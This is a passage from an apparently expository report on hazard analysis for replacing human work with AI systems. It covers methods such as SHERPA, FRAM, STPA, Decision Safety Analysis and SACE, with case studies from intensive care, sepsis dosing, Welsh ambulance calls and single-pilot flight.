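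The same reasoning applies to the 18 interviews about blood thinners, which ended when three in a row had added no functions. If one interviewee in ten would mention a certain function, there is a 73% chance that three in a row won't (0.9³). If only one in 50 would mention it, there is a 70% chance that none of the 18 will (0.98¹⁸).

Two or three people who know different parts of the work are a safer choice than one outstanding analyst. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* cautions that a strong evaluator won't consistently find many problems in every interface, and the example of Suokas's most experienced practitioner supports the same caution. For the triage desk, a night nurse, a receptionist and an outside observer would probably find more than five day nurses. The formulas can't confirm this, because they have no term for how different the analysts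 are.

### SHERPA and FRAM on a surgical ward

Using two methods is another way to vary what analysts notice. Sujan and colleagues used SHERPA and FRAM to study how staff respond when a patient gets worse after an operation, in a 54-bed surgical emergency unit at an English teaching hospital. One researcher with experience in both methods did both analyses, so the study is a reflection on professional practice and not a trial. The researcher could use what they learned from one analysis in the other, and the two analyses drew on different numbers of staff.

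For SHERPA, the researcher divided the task into eight subgoals, from watching for signs of distress to carrying out a plan for urgent care. The researcher and the staff found credible failures for every step. For example, a nurse who is away from the bedside may notice distress too late, or a junior doctor may open the wrong patient's record. The staff's suggestions followed closely from these failures and included adequate staffing, better training and a way for patients to raise concerns themselves.

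The FRAM analysis explained why the work varied. The protocol sets times for measuring pulse, blood pressure and other vital signs, but a nurse may let a patient sleep or go first to somebody who seems more ill. A doctor who is worried about a patient may ask for more frequent measurements and want to hear about smaller changes than the protocol requires. If a consultant postpones an operation until the morning, when more staff are available, somebody has to keep reassessing the patient overnight, a function that doesn't exist when the operation goes ahead at once.

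The suggestions from FRAM were broader, such as arranging rooms so that staff could share concerns more easily, and planning for how a patient's condition might develop when the patient is admitted. Sujan and colleagues acknowledge that such proposals can be harder to connect to a particular risk and may be beyond a project team's authority. They also found that HTA let analysts study small tasks, such as using a device's screen, in more detail than they would normally attempt with FRAM.

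The researchers don't claim that either method is superior, and the study's design wouldn't support that claim. They argue for using both, and add that an experienced analyst can take either method beyond its usual limits. For instance, an analyst using SHERPA might notice that staff find a procedure unclear, then investigate how the hospital writes its procedures.

In the FRAM analysis, staff tried to stay aware of patients who were not assigned to them, so that they would know what to look for if a colleague needed help. The HTA includes monitoring the patient, but none of its steps covers watching a colleague's patients. An automated monitoring system that sent each alert only to the assigned nurse could therefore satisfy every monitoring step in the HTA and still leave other staff less aware of that nurse's patients.

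## From a list of human functions to a hazard model of the AI system

Once analysts have listed what a person achieves, they must turn the list into a hazard model of the new system. Several groups have adapted older hazard analysis methods for this. A group at the University of York starts with a simple model of control that applies equally well to a person and a machine.

### Sense, understand, decide, act

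Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022), in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, describe an autonomous system as one that senses its surroundings, understands them by building a model from the sensor readings, decides how to respond, and acts. It repeats the cycle as the surroundings change.

With these headings, an analyst can mark which parts of a job move from a person to the machine. In a conventional system, a person either interprets the situation and decides what to do, or supervises software that follows rules people wrote in advance. In the autonomous systems that Osborne and colleagues study, the machine does both the interpreting and the deciding without supervision. They point out that people also used their general knowledge to deal with events nobody had planned for. In 2022, they wrote that machines performed well only on narrow tasks. AI systems have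 become much more general since then, but a hospital still has to show that its triage system can handle unplanned events before it removes the nurse who used to handle them.

Understanding and deciding can be hard to separate. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, give the example of a medical device that classifies a patient's vital signs, which is understanding, and chooses whether to increase the medication, which is deciding. They add that deciding not to increase it can also cause harm by delaying treatment. In the invented emergency department, noticing that the man with stomach pain has gone grey is understanding, and moving him up the queue is a decision. Keeping him in the same place is also a decision, but an analyst who looks only for actions won't list it.

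### Decision Safety Analysis

Osborne and colleagues built a five-step method, Decision Safety Analysis, around this model. The method relies on an operational domain model, which describes the conditions the system is meant to work in, such as the people, road layouts and weather it may encounter. The analyst then does the following.

1. Identify the features of the surroundings that matter to the task.
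2. Find the points where the system must choose, and list its options at each one.
3. Combine every option with the real state of the surroundings and with the state recorded in the system's own model, known as its belief state.
4. Work out the outcome of each combination and pick out the hazardous ones.
5. Change the design or write safety requirements to deal with them.

One example is a driverless passenger shuttle approaching a roundabout in Britain, where traffic comes from the right. The shuttle can enter, or stop and wait. A cyclist on the roundabout to its right is relevant to that choice, but a pedestrian on the footpath 20 metres behind it is not. Entering in front of the cyclist is hazardous. Waiting when there is no cyclist can also be hazardous, because a vehicle behind may run into the shuttle if it brakes unexpectedly. The analyst describes every hazardous scenario by stating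 what the system is doing, the relevant state of the surroundings, and the decision.

Another example concerns small robots that deliver packages in a university building. A robot approaches a blind corner with an object in its path. It can continue at its current speed, slow down, take another route, or stop and wait. The corner may or may not exist, and the robot's model may or may not include it, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Osborne and colleagues give outcomes for 14 of them, which the table below condenses.

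| Corner exists | Corner in robot's model | Same speed | Slower | Another route | Stop and wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Hazardous | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Correct | Safe but inefficient |
| Yes | No | Hazardous | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Safe, but from a wrong understanding | Safe but inefficient |
| No | Yes | Safe, but points to a software fault | Safe, but points to a software fault | Safe, but points to a software fault | Potentially unsafe, because sudden |
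| No | No | Correct | Safe, but points to a software fault | Not given | Not given |

The last cell should have an entry because a sudden stop would surprise people behind the robot just as much even if the robot's model were correct.

Filling in the outcomes also takes judgement. In the blind-corner example, stopping to wait is safe but inefficient. In a similar table by Hawkins and colleagues, for a robot with an object in its path, stopping creates a possible obstruction hazard. Osborne co-wrote both documents. The later table apparently includes keeping the corridor clear as a function, which the earlier one does not.

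The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of facts. With m options and k yes-or-no facts about the surroundings, there are m × 4ᵏ combinations, because each fact can be true or false in reality and true or false in the system's model. The robot's table treats the corner and the object as a single fact. Varying them separately would give 4 × 4² = 64 combinations, and five facts would give 4,096. Analysts therefore have to leave out facts that can't affect the decision. The pedestrian behind the shuttle is easy to leave out, but the choice is harder in a judgement task, where knowing which facts matter is much of the expert's skill.

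Osborne and colleagues used the hazardous outcomes to derive requirements, such as slowing to 0.25 metres per second near a blind corner. Another requires the building's management system to enforce lower speeds at permanent corners. That system has no information about temporary ones, such as those created by a bag leaning against a desk, so the robot has to detect those itself. It could do so by checking whether its depth camera has a shorter view than usual at that spot.

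The whole process produced 32 safety requirements, three of them for the building's management system. To test its efficiency, the team also ran a full HAZOP on the robots' task, which generated 834 lines of analysis but no further requirements for the robots. This is good evidence that the shorter process saves work, but weaker evidence that the requirements are complete, because the team applied both methods to the same diagrams of the robots' decisions, and anything missing from the diagrams would be missing from both results.

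Osborne and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They write that the model must fully represent the scenario, that further work is needed to show that it does, and that a gap in the description of the surroundings could hide critical interactions. They had also tried the method on only one robot system, in a controllable building. At the triage desk, a diagram drawn from the written procedure would have the same gap as the earlier task analysis, so the five steps would not cover decisions about patients who are already waiting.

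### Guidewords for machine perception

A decision that fits a system's model of the situation can still be wrong if the model is inaccurate, so analysts also examine perception separately. HAZOP guidewords originally described flows through pipes, where "more" and "less" have obvious meanings. Hawkins and colleagues reinterpret them for perception and suggest adding "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". The right-hand column applies the guidewords to an invented triage system with a camera in the waiting room.

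| Guideword | Meaning for perception | In the waiting room |
|---|---|---|
| More | The system detects more objects than are present | It counts a patient and a reflection as two people |
| Less | It detects fewer than are present | It counts two people sitting close together as one |
| As well as | It includes something extra | It adds a visitor to the list of patients |
| Part of | It detects only part of an object | It detects a patient's face but not the hand pressed to the chest |
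| Other than | It puts an object in the wrong class | It classes an unconscious patient as asleep |
| Intermittent | It detects or classifies an object only some of the time | It loses track of a patient whenever somebody walks past |
| Erroneous but credible | It produces wrong information that looks plausible | It attaches one patient's normal pulse to another's record |

Intermittent classification contributed to the death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018, when an Uber test car struck her in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software kept changing its classification of her as she crossed the road, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which made her path harder to predict. A waiting-room camera system with the same fault would lose its earlier view of a patient and could not compare it with a later one.

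"Erroneous but credible" is especially useful for judgement tasks. A nurse who sees a pulse of 38 for a patient who looks well will check the finger clip, but a pulse of 72 from the wrong patient will go unquestioned unless somebody notices that the patient looks far too ill for it. By asking about plausible errors, an analyst may therefore discover that the nurse compares the numbers with how the patient looks, a function that a system reading only the numbers can't perform.

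Like SHERPA's error types, the guidewords help only with what the analyst has already listed.

### STPA and computer-aided diagnosis

Many medical AI systems advise a clinician, who makes the decision. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, used STPA to analyse this arrangement. Their system proposes a diagnosis and explains it, and they demonstrated it on images of melanomas and harmless moles.

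They began with four losses to prevent, including harm to the patient and the clinician's loss of trust in the system. They then named five hazards, including relying too heavily on the system and dismissing its advice without considering it. Next they drew the control structure. The clinician runs the system, asks for clarification, verifies its output and makes the final decision, while the system supplies the diagnosis and the explanation.

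The team defined five control actions and asked whether a hazard could arise if each action didn't happen, if it happened, if it came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it stopped too soon or lasted too long. They identified 12 unsafe control actions, such as a clinician failing to review a diagnosis properly. They then looked for causes and found 22 loss scenarios. In one, the explanation is technically correct but doesn't match how the clinician thinks about the case, so the clinician misreads it. They turned the results into six design guidelines.

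Hagiwara and colleagues deliberately left out data quality, algorithm failures and image acquisition. The patient and the imaging equipment appear in their diagram only as context. This is a reasonable limit for a study of interaction, but a hospital could not use the result as a complete hazard model. A blurred image could lead to a missed melanoma even if the clinician and the software interacted as intended.

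The model also groups most of the clinician's own judgement into a single control action, making the final decision from the output and personal expertise. A dermatologist might ask whether a mole has changed, or compare it with the patient's other moles. If the software led dermatologists to do these things less often, an analyst using this control structure would have no obvious place to record it.

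The team concedes that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to be complete, but claims that its structured reasoning covers all relevant interaction failures. The study doesn't support that claim, because nobody outside the team repeated the analysis. When Hulme and colleagues tested STPA on other systems, they found only weak to moderate reliability.

Designers can find a requirement hard to meet even when it follows sensibly from a hazard. Under one guideline, the interface should indicate when different explanations of a diagnosis conflict. To measure conflict, Hagiwara and colleagues ran two methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a diagnosis, then divided the area highlighted by both by the area highlighted by at least one. This is the same calculation as any-two agreement between analysts. They treat a score of 0.4 or less as low agreement that may call for a warning. Over 40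 images, the mean score was 0.13 and the variance 0.01. With those figures, more than four images in five must score below 0.4, whatever the shape of the distribution, so the warning would appear almost constantly. Their example of low agreement scores 0.363, well above the mean. No clinicians took part in the evaluation, but the team plans to study them next.

### PHASE and the people who build the system

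Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA to cover more of what the diagnosis study excludes. They developed their guideline, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), by analysing three systems: a Dutch early warning system for sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian system that sets insulin doses, and software that generates storyboard images from text.

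PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA but changes what analysts look for. In the first step, they consider losses such as privacy and creativity as well as injury, and they include data collection and model development within the system's boundaries, along with the model's use. In the sepsis case, the data team could choose the wrong clinical measurements, which would make the model misleading long before a doctor saw an alert.

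The second step allows a component's role to change. If a hospital leaves doctors free to ignore the sepsis alerts, the system gives them information. If the hospital requires doctors to follow the alerts, the system constrains their decisions and becomes a controller, although the software is the same. An analyst therefore can't use the software's specification alone to tell which human functions remain.

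In the third step, analysts look for poor design decisions and failures of coordination between teams as well as malfunctions. In the fourth, they consider losses caused by changes to the AI system, because retraining, an update or a new use can make the safeguards designed for the original version inadequate. When harm occurs, analysts can trace it back through the same diagrams. A misdiagnosis might come from a gap in the training data, a fault in the model, a doctor who misunderstood the alert, or several of these together.

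An analysis with the wider boundary can still lack good information about the human work inside it. For the sepsis case, the lead author relied mainly on a published paper and a preliminary meeting with the developer and data scientist, then checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. Neonatal nurses were not a main source, although Crandall and Getchell-Reiter had found that neonatal nurses used signs of illness missing from their training materials. A hazard model based mainly on developers' accounts could easily omit those signs. Rismani and colleagues accept that the result depends on the analyst, and suggest that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists.

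### What SACE asks analysts to establish

Hawkins and colleagues provide a fuller process for showing that an autonomous system is safe enough to deploy. The July 2026 edition mainly revises the final stage, on verification, so most of the guidance dates from 2022.

Analysts first establish what the system does by itself and what people still do. They then describe where it will work, in enough detail to reveal differences that affect safety. "Doors" is too broad a category for an office robot, because a laser sensor may not detect a translucent one, and "people" is too broad for a shuttle bus, because children and adults differ in ways that matter for safety. At the triage desk, "a waiting patient" may be too broad if some patients sit behind a pillar or can't speak to staff.

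Analysts next describe the scenarios that can arise and the system's interactions with everything it may meet, including people and objects that have no part in its job. They then examine each decision much as in Decision Safety Analysis. In one example, a patient's blood sugar rises and an insulin pump's model records the rise correctly, but the pump keeps the infusion rate the same. A test of perception alone would find nothing wrong.

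Hawkins and colleagues also want analysts to check that they have identified every hazardous scenario and considered all the relevant people, surroundings, decisions and outcomes. They suggest an independent review by a qualified person, or further analysis such as simulation. For the operating scenarios, they also suggest comparing them with data from systems in use. This comparison is probably the strongest check, because a reviewer who has only the analysts' documents may overlook what the analysts overlooked, just as the mechanics overlooked what had been pruned from the fault trees.

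Finally, analysts write requirements for the whole system and divide them among its parts, preserving each requirement's purpose at every level. They also look for new failures that the design introduces. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a system can meet every identified safety requirement and still do something else dangerous. For example, the cameras chosen for a shuttle may work poorly in strong, low sunlight, so it drives too close to the footpath.

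The process in the guidance starts from a concept for the new system, based on what its users need. None of its 31 activities is a study of how people did the job before. A team that has already listed the human functions can use that list when it writes the concept and the scenarios.

### The objection to substitution

When a machine takes a person's place in the diagram, the rest of the work may change too. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued that automation changes the work itself, and that people adapt their skills and routines in response. The first half of the title refers to lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which designers used to divide work between them. Woods and Hollnagel have called the belief that a machine can replace a person without changing the rest of the work the "substitution myth".

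The triage desk shows how this could happen. Suppose the AI system takes over the choice of urgency, and the nurse continues to watch the waiting room. The nurse no longer needs to talk to each arriving patient for several minutes, so the conversations get shorter. After a few weeks, the nurse has a much vaguer idea of how each person looked on arrival and notices fewer changes. Automating the choice of urgency has therefore damaged the nurse's monitoring of the waiting room, which the hospital had meant to leave alone.

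The objection also applies to the machine, because some of its failures have no close human counterpart, and an analyst who asks only how the nurse might fail will miss them. Osborne and colleagues mention an office robot whose software doesn't account for the danger of a blind corner or a wet floor, which most adults would recognise without instruction. Hawkins and colleagues describe lighting that makes a system detect objects that aren't there. They also note that identical components fail in the same way when they receive the same inputs, so a second copy of a model is a much poorer check than a second nurse. A retrained model can treat a whole class of patients differently from one day to the next, whereas a nurse's judgement usually changes more slowly.

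A defender of function lists can accept all this and still use the list as a starting point. A person or a machine still has to detect when a waiting patient gets worse, so the list is useful even if the work around it changes. The analyst then adds the functions that automation creates, such as checking that the system is still working, and uses guidewords and control diagrams to find failures specific to the machine. The objection applies to analysts who only divide the old list between human and machine.

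This reply answers only part of the objection. To extend the list properly, the analyst has to predict how people will adapt to the new system, and nobody can do that reliably before those people have used it. The analyst can ask the nurse what would change, run a trial and look for the shorter conversations, but some adaptations will appear only later.

### The triage system with and without one function

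A small hazard table shows what depends on a single entry in the list. In this version of the invented hospital, the AI system reads the arrival form and measurements and puts the patients in order. The hospital plans for the nurse to spend the time saved helping in the treatment rooms. The last column shows what happens to each requirement if the analyst never lists the function "to notice that a waiting patient has got worse".

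| Function | Deviation | Hazard | Requirement | If the analyst omits the function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To obtain measurements | A reading belongs to somebody else | The patient's urgency rests on wrong data | Staff confirm the patient's identity before each reading | Remains |
| To assign urgency | The level is too low | A very ill patient has low priority | The system refers unusual cases to a senior nurse | Remains |
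| To order the queue | The order changes too late | An urgent patient waits behind others | The system reorders the queue whenever a level changes | Remains, but only arrivals trigger it |
| To notice that a waiting patient has got worse | Nobody looks | The patient keeps an outdated level | A named person reassesses waiting patients | Disappears |
| To notice that a waiting patient has got worse | Somebody looks too late | The patient goes too long without treatment | Checks have a maximum interval, and a missed check triggers an alert | Disappears |
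| To notice that a waiting patient has got worse | The observer doesn't know how the patient looked before | The observer misses the change | Staff record the patient's appearance on arrival for later comparison | Disappears |
| To notice that a waiting patient has got worse | The news reaches the record but not the queue | The patient keeps an outdated place | A reassessment can change the urgency level | Disappears |
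| To notice that a waiting patient has got worse | Staff assume that the system is watching | Nobody watches the room | The display states that the system doesn't monitor waiting patients | Disappears |

Five of the eight requirements disappear, and the one about reordering the queue covers fewer situations. The remaining rows still look complete.

The omission also affects the analysis of decisions. For a patient who is already waiting, the system could leave the order alone, ask a nurse to look, or move the patient to the front. If the analyst includes the fact "the patient has got worse", there are 3 × 4 = 12 combinations of option, reality and belief state. In one of them, the patient has got worse, the system's model doesn't include the change, and the order stays the same. If the analyst omits that fact, only the three options remain, and leaving the order alone looks safe because the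 urgency level was correct when the nurse or the system assigned it.

Listing the function also lets the team put a number in the requirement. Suppose the hospital's doctors say that a patient who gets worse must see one of them within 20 minutes, and that freeing a doctor can take 8 minutes. Staff then have 12 minutes to notice the change, so they must check each patient at least every 12 minutes. The team may find that it can't meet this limit if the nurse is in the treatment rooms. It can then keep the nurse at the desk, assign somebody else or change the plan before a patient comes to harm.

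### Checks that can reveal a missing function

Analysts can check for missing functions by tracing each hazard back to the function that should prevent it. The best hazards for this check come from outside the list, such as those in the hospital's incident reports. If a report describes a patient who collapsed while waiting, the analyst asks which function should have protected that patient. None of the first three functions in the table does, so the analyst knows that a function is missing.

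Tracing forwards from each hazard to a requirement finds a different sort of gap. Hagiwara and colleagues publish a table that matches their guidelines to the unsafe control actions they address. The table covers actions 2 to 12 but not action 1. Action 2 concerns a wrong diagnosis, so action 1 may well concern a missing one. The team might have dealt with it elsewhere, but the table lets a reader spot the omission and ask about it.

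A recorded link between a hazard and a function can also be misleading. An analyst might link the hazard "a patient gets worse unnoticed" to the function "to obtain measurements", and the tracing would look complete. But staff take the measurements only once, on arrival, so they would not show that a patient got worse later. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask analysts to explain why a lower-level requirement is enough to satisfy the one above it, not just record that the two are related. Tracing also cannot reveal a hazard and its function if both are missing.

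Searching for outputs that nobody uses can help with some of those cases. It extends FRAM's check for unconnected aspects to the change from the old arrangement to the new one. The analyst lists everything the nurse produces today, including remarks, and finds out who uses each item. The doctors use the nurse's reports that a patient is getting worse, but nothing in the new design produces them. The nurse may also type "wife says he isn't himself" in the notes on the arrival form. If the AI system reads only the tick boxes, that note is an output with no user in the new design, and the analyst should find out what it used to achieve.

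The last check is to repeat the analysis after deployment, when people have had time to adapt to the system. Hawkins and colleagues limit their guidance to work done before deployment, while Rismani and colleagues want analysts to return to the control diagrams as the model, its users and the organisation change. An update or retraining is an obvious reason to do so. Analysts can also look at how staff use the system. If nurses override its order several times a shift, each override may point to a function missing from the list.

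Changes outside the software matter too. Suppose the hospital keeps the nurse at the desk and relies on the nurse's view of the chairs for regular checks. Six months later, builders turn the desk to face a new entrance. The AI system and its requirements haven't changed, but the nurse now has to get up to see the patients. An analyst who repeats the work and sits at the desk again will find this on the first evening.

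## Case reports from hospitals, ambulance control and the flight deck

Unlike the invented triage desk, reports of real projects can prove that analysts overlook functions, as when researchers find staff performing a function that the procedure or an earlier list left out. Case reports don't show how often this happens, because nobody counts the projects in which no one looked or no one published. They are also weak evidence about which method finds the most functions, as researchers who tried three methods on an intensive care project explained.

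### Intravenous medication in intensive care

The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* is a web page describing a project on drugs given in intensive care. The project began because staff make many errors when they prepare and give intravenous drugs, and a highly automated infusion pump might reduce them. The project examined what assurance patients, staff and regulators would need, and whether existing safety methods could provide it.

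One risk of such a pump is that it would remove tasks through which staff may incidentally build up their awareness of a patient. For example, a nurse who comes to the bedside to change a syringe may also notice that the patient is restless, or that the last change of dose has had little effect. The written procedure doesn't list observing the patient as a step, so an analyst who works through it will assign the syringe change to the pump and overlook what the nurse learns from the visit.

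This kind of omission is harder to catch than the one in the pharmacist's read-back, where a single step served two functions and an analyst could ask about that step. If a nurse's awareness of a patient comes from many small tasks, removing any one of them does little damage. An analyst who reviews the tasks one at a time could reasonably approve removing each of them, which would leave the nurse with almost no reason to visit the bed. The loss would matter most when the pump couldn't handle a situation and returned control to a nurse who had not been following the case.

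A hospital could respond by scheduling visits just to look at the patient, or by displaying what the pump has done and how the patient responded. A display can show only what its designers thought to include, so it is at best a partial substitute. Interviews can reveal such a function, but measuring how much awareness depends on each task would require a trial.

The project team compared FRAM, SHERPA and SMART, which is a set of tools built around bow-tie analysis. A bow-tie diagram has the hazard in the middle, the barriers that should prevent it on one side, and the barriers that should limit the harm if it happens on the other. The analyst asks how many barriers there are, how good they are and what could weaken them. The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* gives a typical issue for each method.

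| Method | Typical issue | What the analyst asks about it | What the method tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRAM | Written prescriptions are rarely complete, although official guidance says they should be | How does this vary with the drug, the staff's experience and time pressure, and why does it make sense to them? | Rare events with severe consequences |
| SHERPA | Somebody prints a label and puts it on the wrong syringe | Which working conditions make this more likely, and can a designer remove them? | Technical faults, such as a network failure that cuts the pump off from the hospital's records |
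| SMART (bow-tie) | The pump wrongly assumes that it has authority to go outside clinical guidelines | Which barriers should stop this, and what could weaken them? | Trade-offs in everyday work and the psychology of errors |

Each issue points to a different sort of function. If prescriptions are rarely complete and patients still get the right drugs, somebody is supplying the missing details from knowledge of the patient and the ward. The wrong label points to the function of making sure each drug matches its description, which staff would probably have named if asked.

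The pump's mistaken authority concerns a function that today's staff don't perform in this form. A doctor who departs from a guideline doesn't first have to authorise the equipment to do so. Once the pump can act outside guidelines, somebody has to grant that authority, withdraw it and check that the pump's record of it is correct. The guidance mentions a software update that cancels a request for authority, but places this outside SHERPA's scope. An analyst who studied only the present unit would leave managing the pump's authority off the list of functions.

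FRAM also led to a separate study of how staff on the unit balance competing demands. The University of York's *New chapter on the use of FRAM published by SAM project* (2021) announced it as a case study of trade-offs in managing infusions. Trade-offs are easy to leave off a list of tasks because they don't belong to any single task. A nurse who gives a drug before finishing the paperwork chooses speed over completeness, and a machine that takes over the task needs a rule for making that choice.

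It is tempting to score the three methods against one another, but the University of York warns that the evaluator effect would distort the result, as would whatever an analyst learned from one method before trying the next. Staff who take part may also mention something useful by chance, whatever the method had prompted them to discuss. The guidance concludes that a comparison free of such problems is impossible. That is right for one project with a few analysts but too pessimistic in general, because researchers could assign many analysts to methods at random. The obstacle is the number needed. Suppose that the share of hazards an analyst finds varies with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that one method is really 10 points better than another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

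2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 10² ≈ 36

analysts for each method. Three methods would take 108 people trained in hazard analysis, far more than a hospital project can recruit. The SAM project's examples are therefore better evidence for using several methods than for preferring one of them.

### Doses for patients with sepsis

Another York project began with an existing AI system, the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. It learned from hospital records which doses tended to precede survival. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards and counted how often the system's decisions and the human clinicians' decisions matched those hazards.

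They derived the hazards from what the system can do. It controls two drugs and can give too little or too much of either. Expert clinicians used the literature and their own opinion to turn these possibilities into scenarios over several rounds. Each scenario also had to be detectable in the records. For each hazard, the table gives the number of recorded situations in which it could arise and the share of those in which clinicians took the hazardous action. The explanations in the last column come from the study.

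| Hazardous decision | Situations | Clinicians who took it | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure, no vasopressors, little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% | The patient was otherwise fairly well |
| High blood pressure, maximum vasopressors | 118,869 | 2.5% | Some patients, such as those with a brain injury, need high pressure |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins, no fluid | 661 | 54% | Pressure in the veins is a poor guide to how much fluid a patient needs |
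| Normal blood pressure, signs of too much fluid, maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37% | Clinicians often give fluid when a patient passes little urine, though it may do harm |

The system made fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians in three of the four scenarios. In the fourth, low pressure in the central veins, the difference was not statistically significant. The significance test probably overstates the certainty, because it treats every decision as independent although many concern the same patient. Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty for each hazardous decision. Overall, clinicians made hazardous decisions at 2.2% of the data points and the retrained system at 1.9%, a relative reduction of 12%.

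That reduction is an improvement only if the decisions were mistakes. When clinicians take a supposedly hazardous action in more than half of the situations where they could, an analyst should ask whether they were doing something that the list omits. In the study, clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure, lower lactate (a chemical that builds up when tissues lack oxygen) and no sedation. The researchers suggest that the clinicians may have decided to tolerate the low pressure.

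If so, the missing function is "to decide what blood pressure this patient needs". The hazards are defined as if the answer were roughly the same for everybody. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians probably took some of the labelled decisions knowingly. Clinicians may, for instance, keep blood pressure high after a bleed around the brain. The team tried to exclude patients whose treatment had been limited or withdrawn, but expected some at the end of life to remain in the data. The records contain the doses but not the reasons for them, so the retrained system learned to avoid both mistakes and deliberate exceptions. It recommended low doses of vasopressors more often than before.

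The researchers did not assess whether patients did better or worse after the labelled decisions. They describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient, and name hazards that a finished system would also have to cover, such as giving fluid quickly to a patient with heart failure. Other analysts can still run a similar check before treating an action as a hazard, by finding out how often experienced staff take it, then showing them a few dozen of those cases and asking why.

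### Emergency calls in Wales

An operator who answers emergency calls has to recognise a cardiac arrest from what the caller says, then get somebody at the scene to start resuscitation. Operators miss about a quarter of cardiac arrests, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022), the plan for a study in the Welsh Ambulance Service. The service was considering software from a Danish company, Corti, that listens to calls and alerts the operator to a likely arrest, but the operator makes the final decision.

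In studies of past calls from Denmark and Sweden, software had recognised cardiac arrests better and faster than operators. But in a later Danish trial with live calls, operators who received its alerts did not improve significantly, although the software alone still outperformed them. Besides recognising an arrest, operators therefore had to judge whether to believe an alert and act on it, a function that didn't exist before the software.

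The trial measured accuracy and speed but did not investigate why the alerts made so little difference. Sujan and colleagues suggest that operators may have lost confidence because of false alarms, or that they were already too good to improve much. The first explanation is plausible. Suppose that one call in 100 concerns a cardiac arrest, and that the software flags 85% of those calls and 3% of the others. Out of 100,000 calls, it flags 850 arrests and 2,970 other calls, so fewer than one alert in four is correct. Operators could reasonably learn to doubt such alerts, though some of the alerts they doubt will be correct.

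The team planned 15 to 20 interviews with operators, paramedics, managers and other staff, followed by a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The interview topics include how the AI might change working practices, how much autonomy it should have and how the service should investigate incidents, but they don't include going back over a real call with an operator. These interviews suit the team's aim of learning what staff think about the system's safety, but they are less likely to reveal which pauses, noises or turns of phrase operators rely on now.

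The University of York has since reported that the team finished describing the conditions the software must work in and setting safety requirements for the whole clinical system. *Information governance as a socio-technical process*, a 2023 paper from the project, explains that the Welsh setting mattered because earlier evaluations took place in densely populated cities. Ambulances in much of Wales have far to travel, and callers speak Welsh or a local form of English.

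A Welsh-speaking operator understands the caller without thinking of it as part of the job, but this function becomes a safety requirement once software has to perform it. According to the protocol, the small number of cardiac arrest calls in Welsh may make training difficult. An analyst who borrowed a list of functions from Copenhagen could easily have missed this function, because the question would not have come up in the same way there. Long ambulance journeys also matter, although they don't add a function. An operator may have to coach a bystander for much longer, which leaves more time for a mistaken dismissal of an alert to do harm.

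A separate Welsh project studied the staff who decide when to send a specialist critical care team. *Algorithmic Assist*, from EMRTS, the national service that provides those teams, reports that two experienced staff monitor all emergency calls in Wales for the few patients who would benefit. The project divides their work into three main decisions, beginning with whether to examine a call record more closely. Listing that decision is valuable because staff must pass over most calls, and a call they pass over probably leaves little trace to analyse later. A designer who began with the records that staff opened would leave out the judgement that selected them.

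### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot could fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to study how this would affect safety. Their reports express their own views, not the agency's. To judge whether the arrangement could be as safe as flying with two pilots, the researchers first had to establish what the second pilot does.

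Roelen (2023), in *Baseline Risk Assessment Framework*, took four broad crew functions from NASA's 1991 breakdown of commercial flying: managing coordination, the aircraft's movement, its flight path and contingencies. He grouped scenarios such as a fuel leak or a closed area of airspace under these functions, using scientific literature, operating manuals and information from pilots. For each event in a scenario, he tabulated what each pilot and the aircraft do now and what they would do with one pilot resting. The table below condenses his entries for a flight that has to avoid bad weather.

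| The second pilot's task today | With one pilot at the controls |
|---|---|
| Detect the weather and alert the pilot flying | The pilot flying and the aircraft detect it |
| Agree a new path with air traffic control | The pilot flying does this |
| Check the path that the pilot flying has selected | No one |
| Monitor the change of path | No one |
| Inform the cabin crew | The pilot flying does this |

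The table's layout shows some losses that a list of the pilot's duties might hide. Two tasks move to the pilot flying and add to the workload, but checking and monitoring are not reassigned. The table describes the aircraft's support for selecting a path in the same words for both arrangements, so it shows no replacement for the check. The pilot flying also checks the air traffic control instructions that the second pilot notes, and that protection disappears too.

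Roelen planned to assign probabilities to the events in each scenario and calculate the risk of each outcome. In an invented example of such a calculation, a pilot selects the wrong path once in 1,000 changes, and a second pilot catches nine in ten of these errors. An error then goes uncorrected once in 10,000 changes with two pilots and once in 1,000 with one. To match the second pilot, an automatic check would have to catch nine in ten of the errors that pilots make in practice, including errors of judgement about which path is best.

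Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, discuss the scenarios in words, without such a calculation. Manufacturers had not supplied details of several planned systems, so the researchers could not estimate how well they would work. They identify cross-checking as one of the second pilot's most important functions. They write that equipment could take over some predictable checks, but not all of them. A pilot who checks their own work is likely to repeat the mistake in at least some cases.

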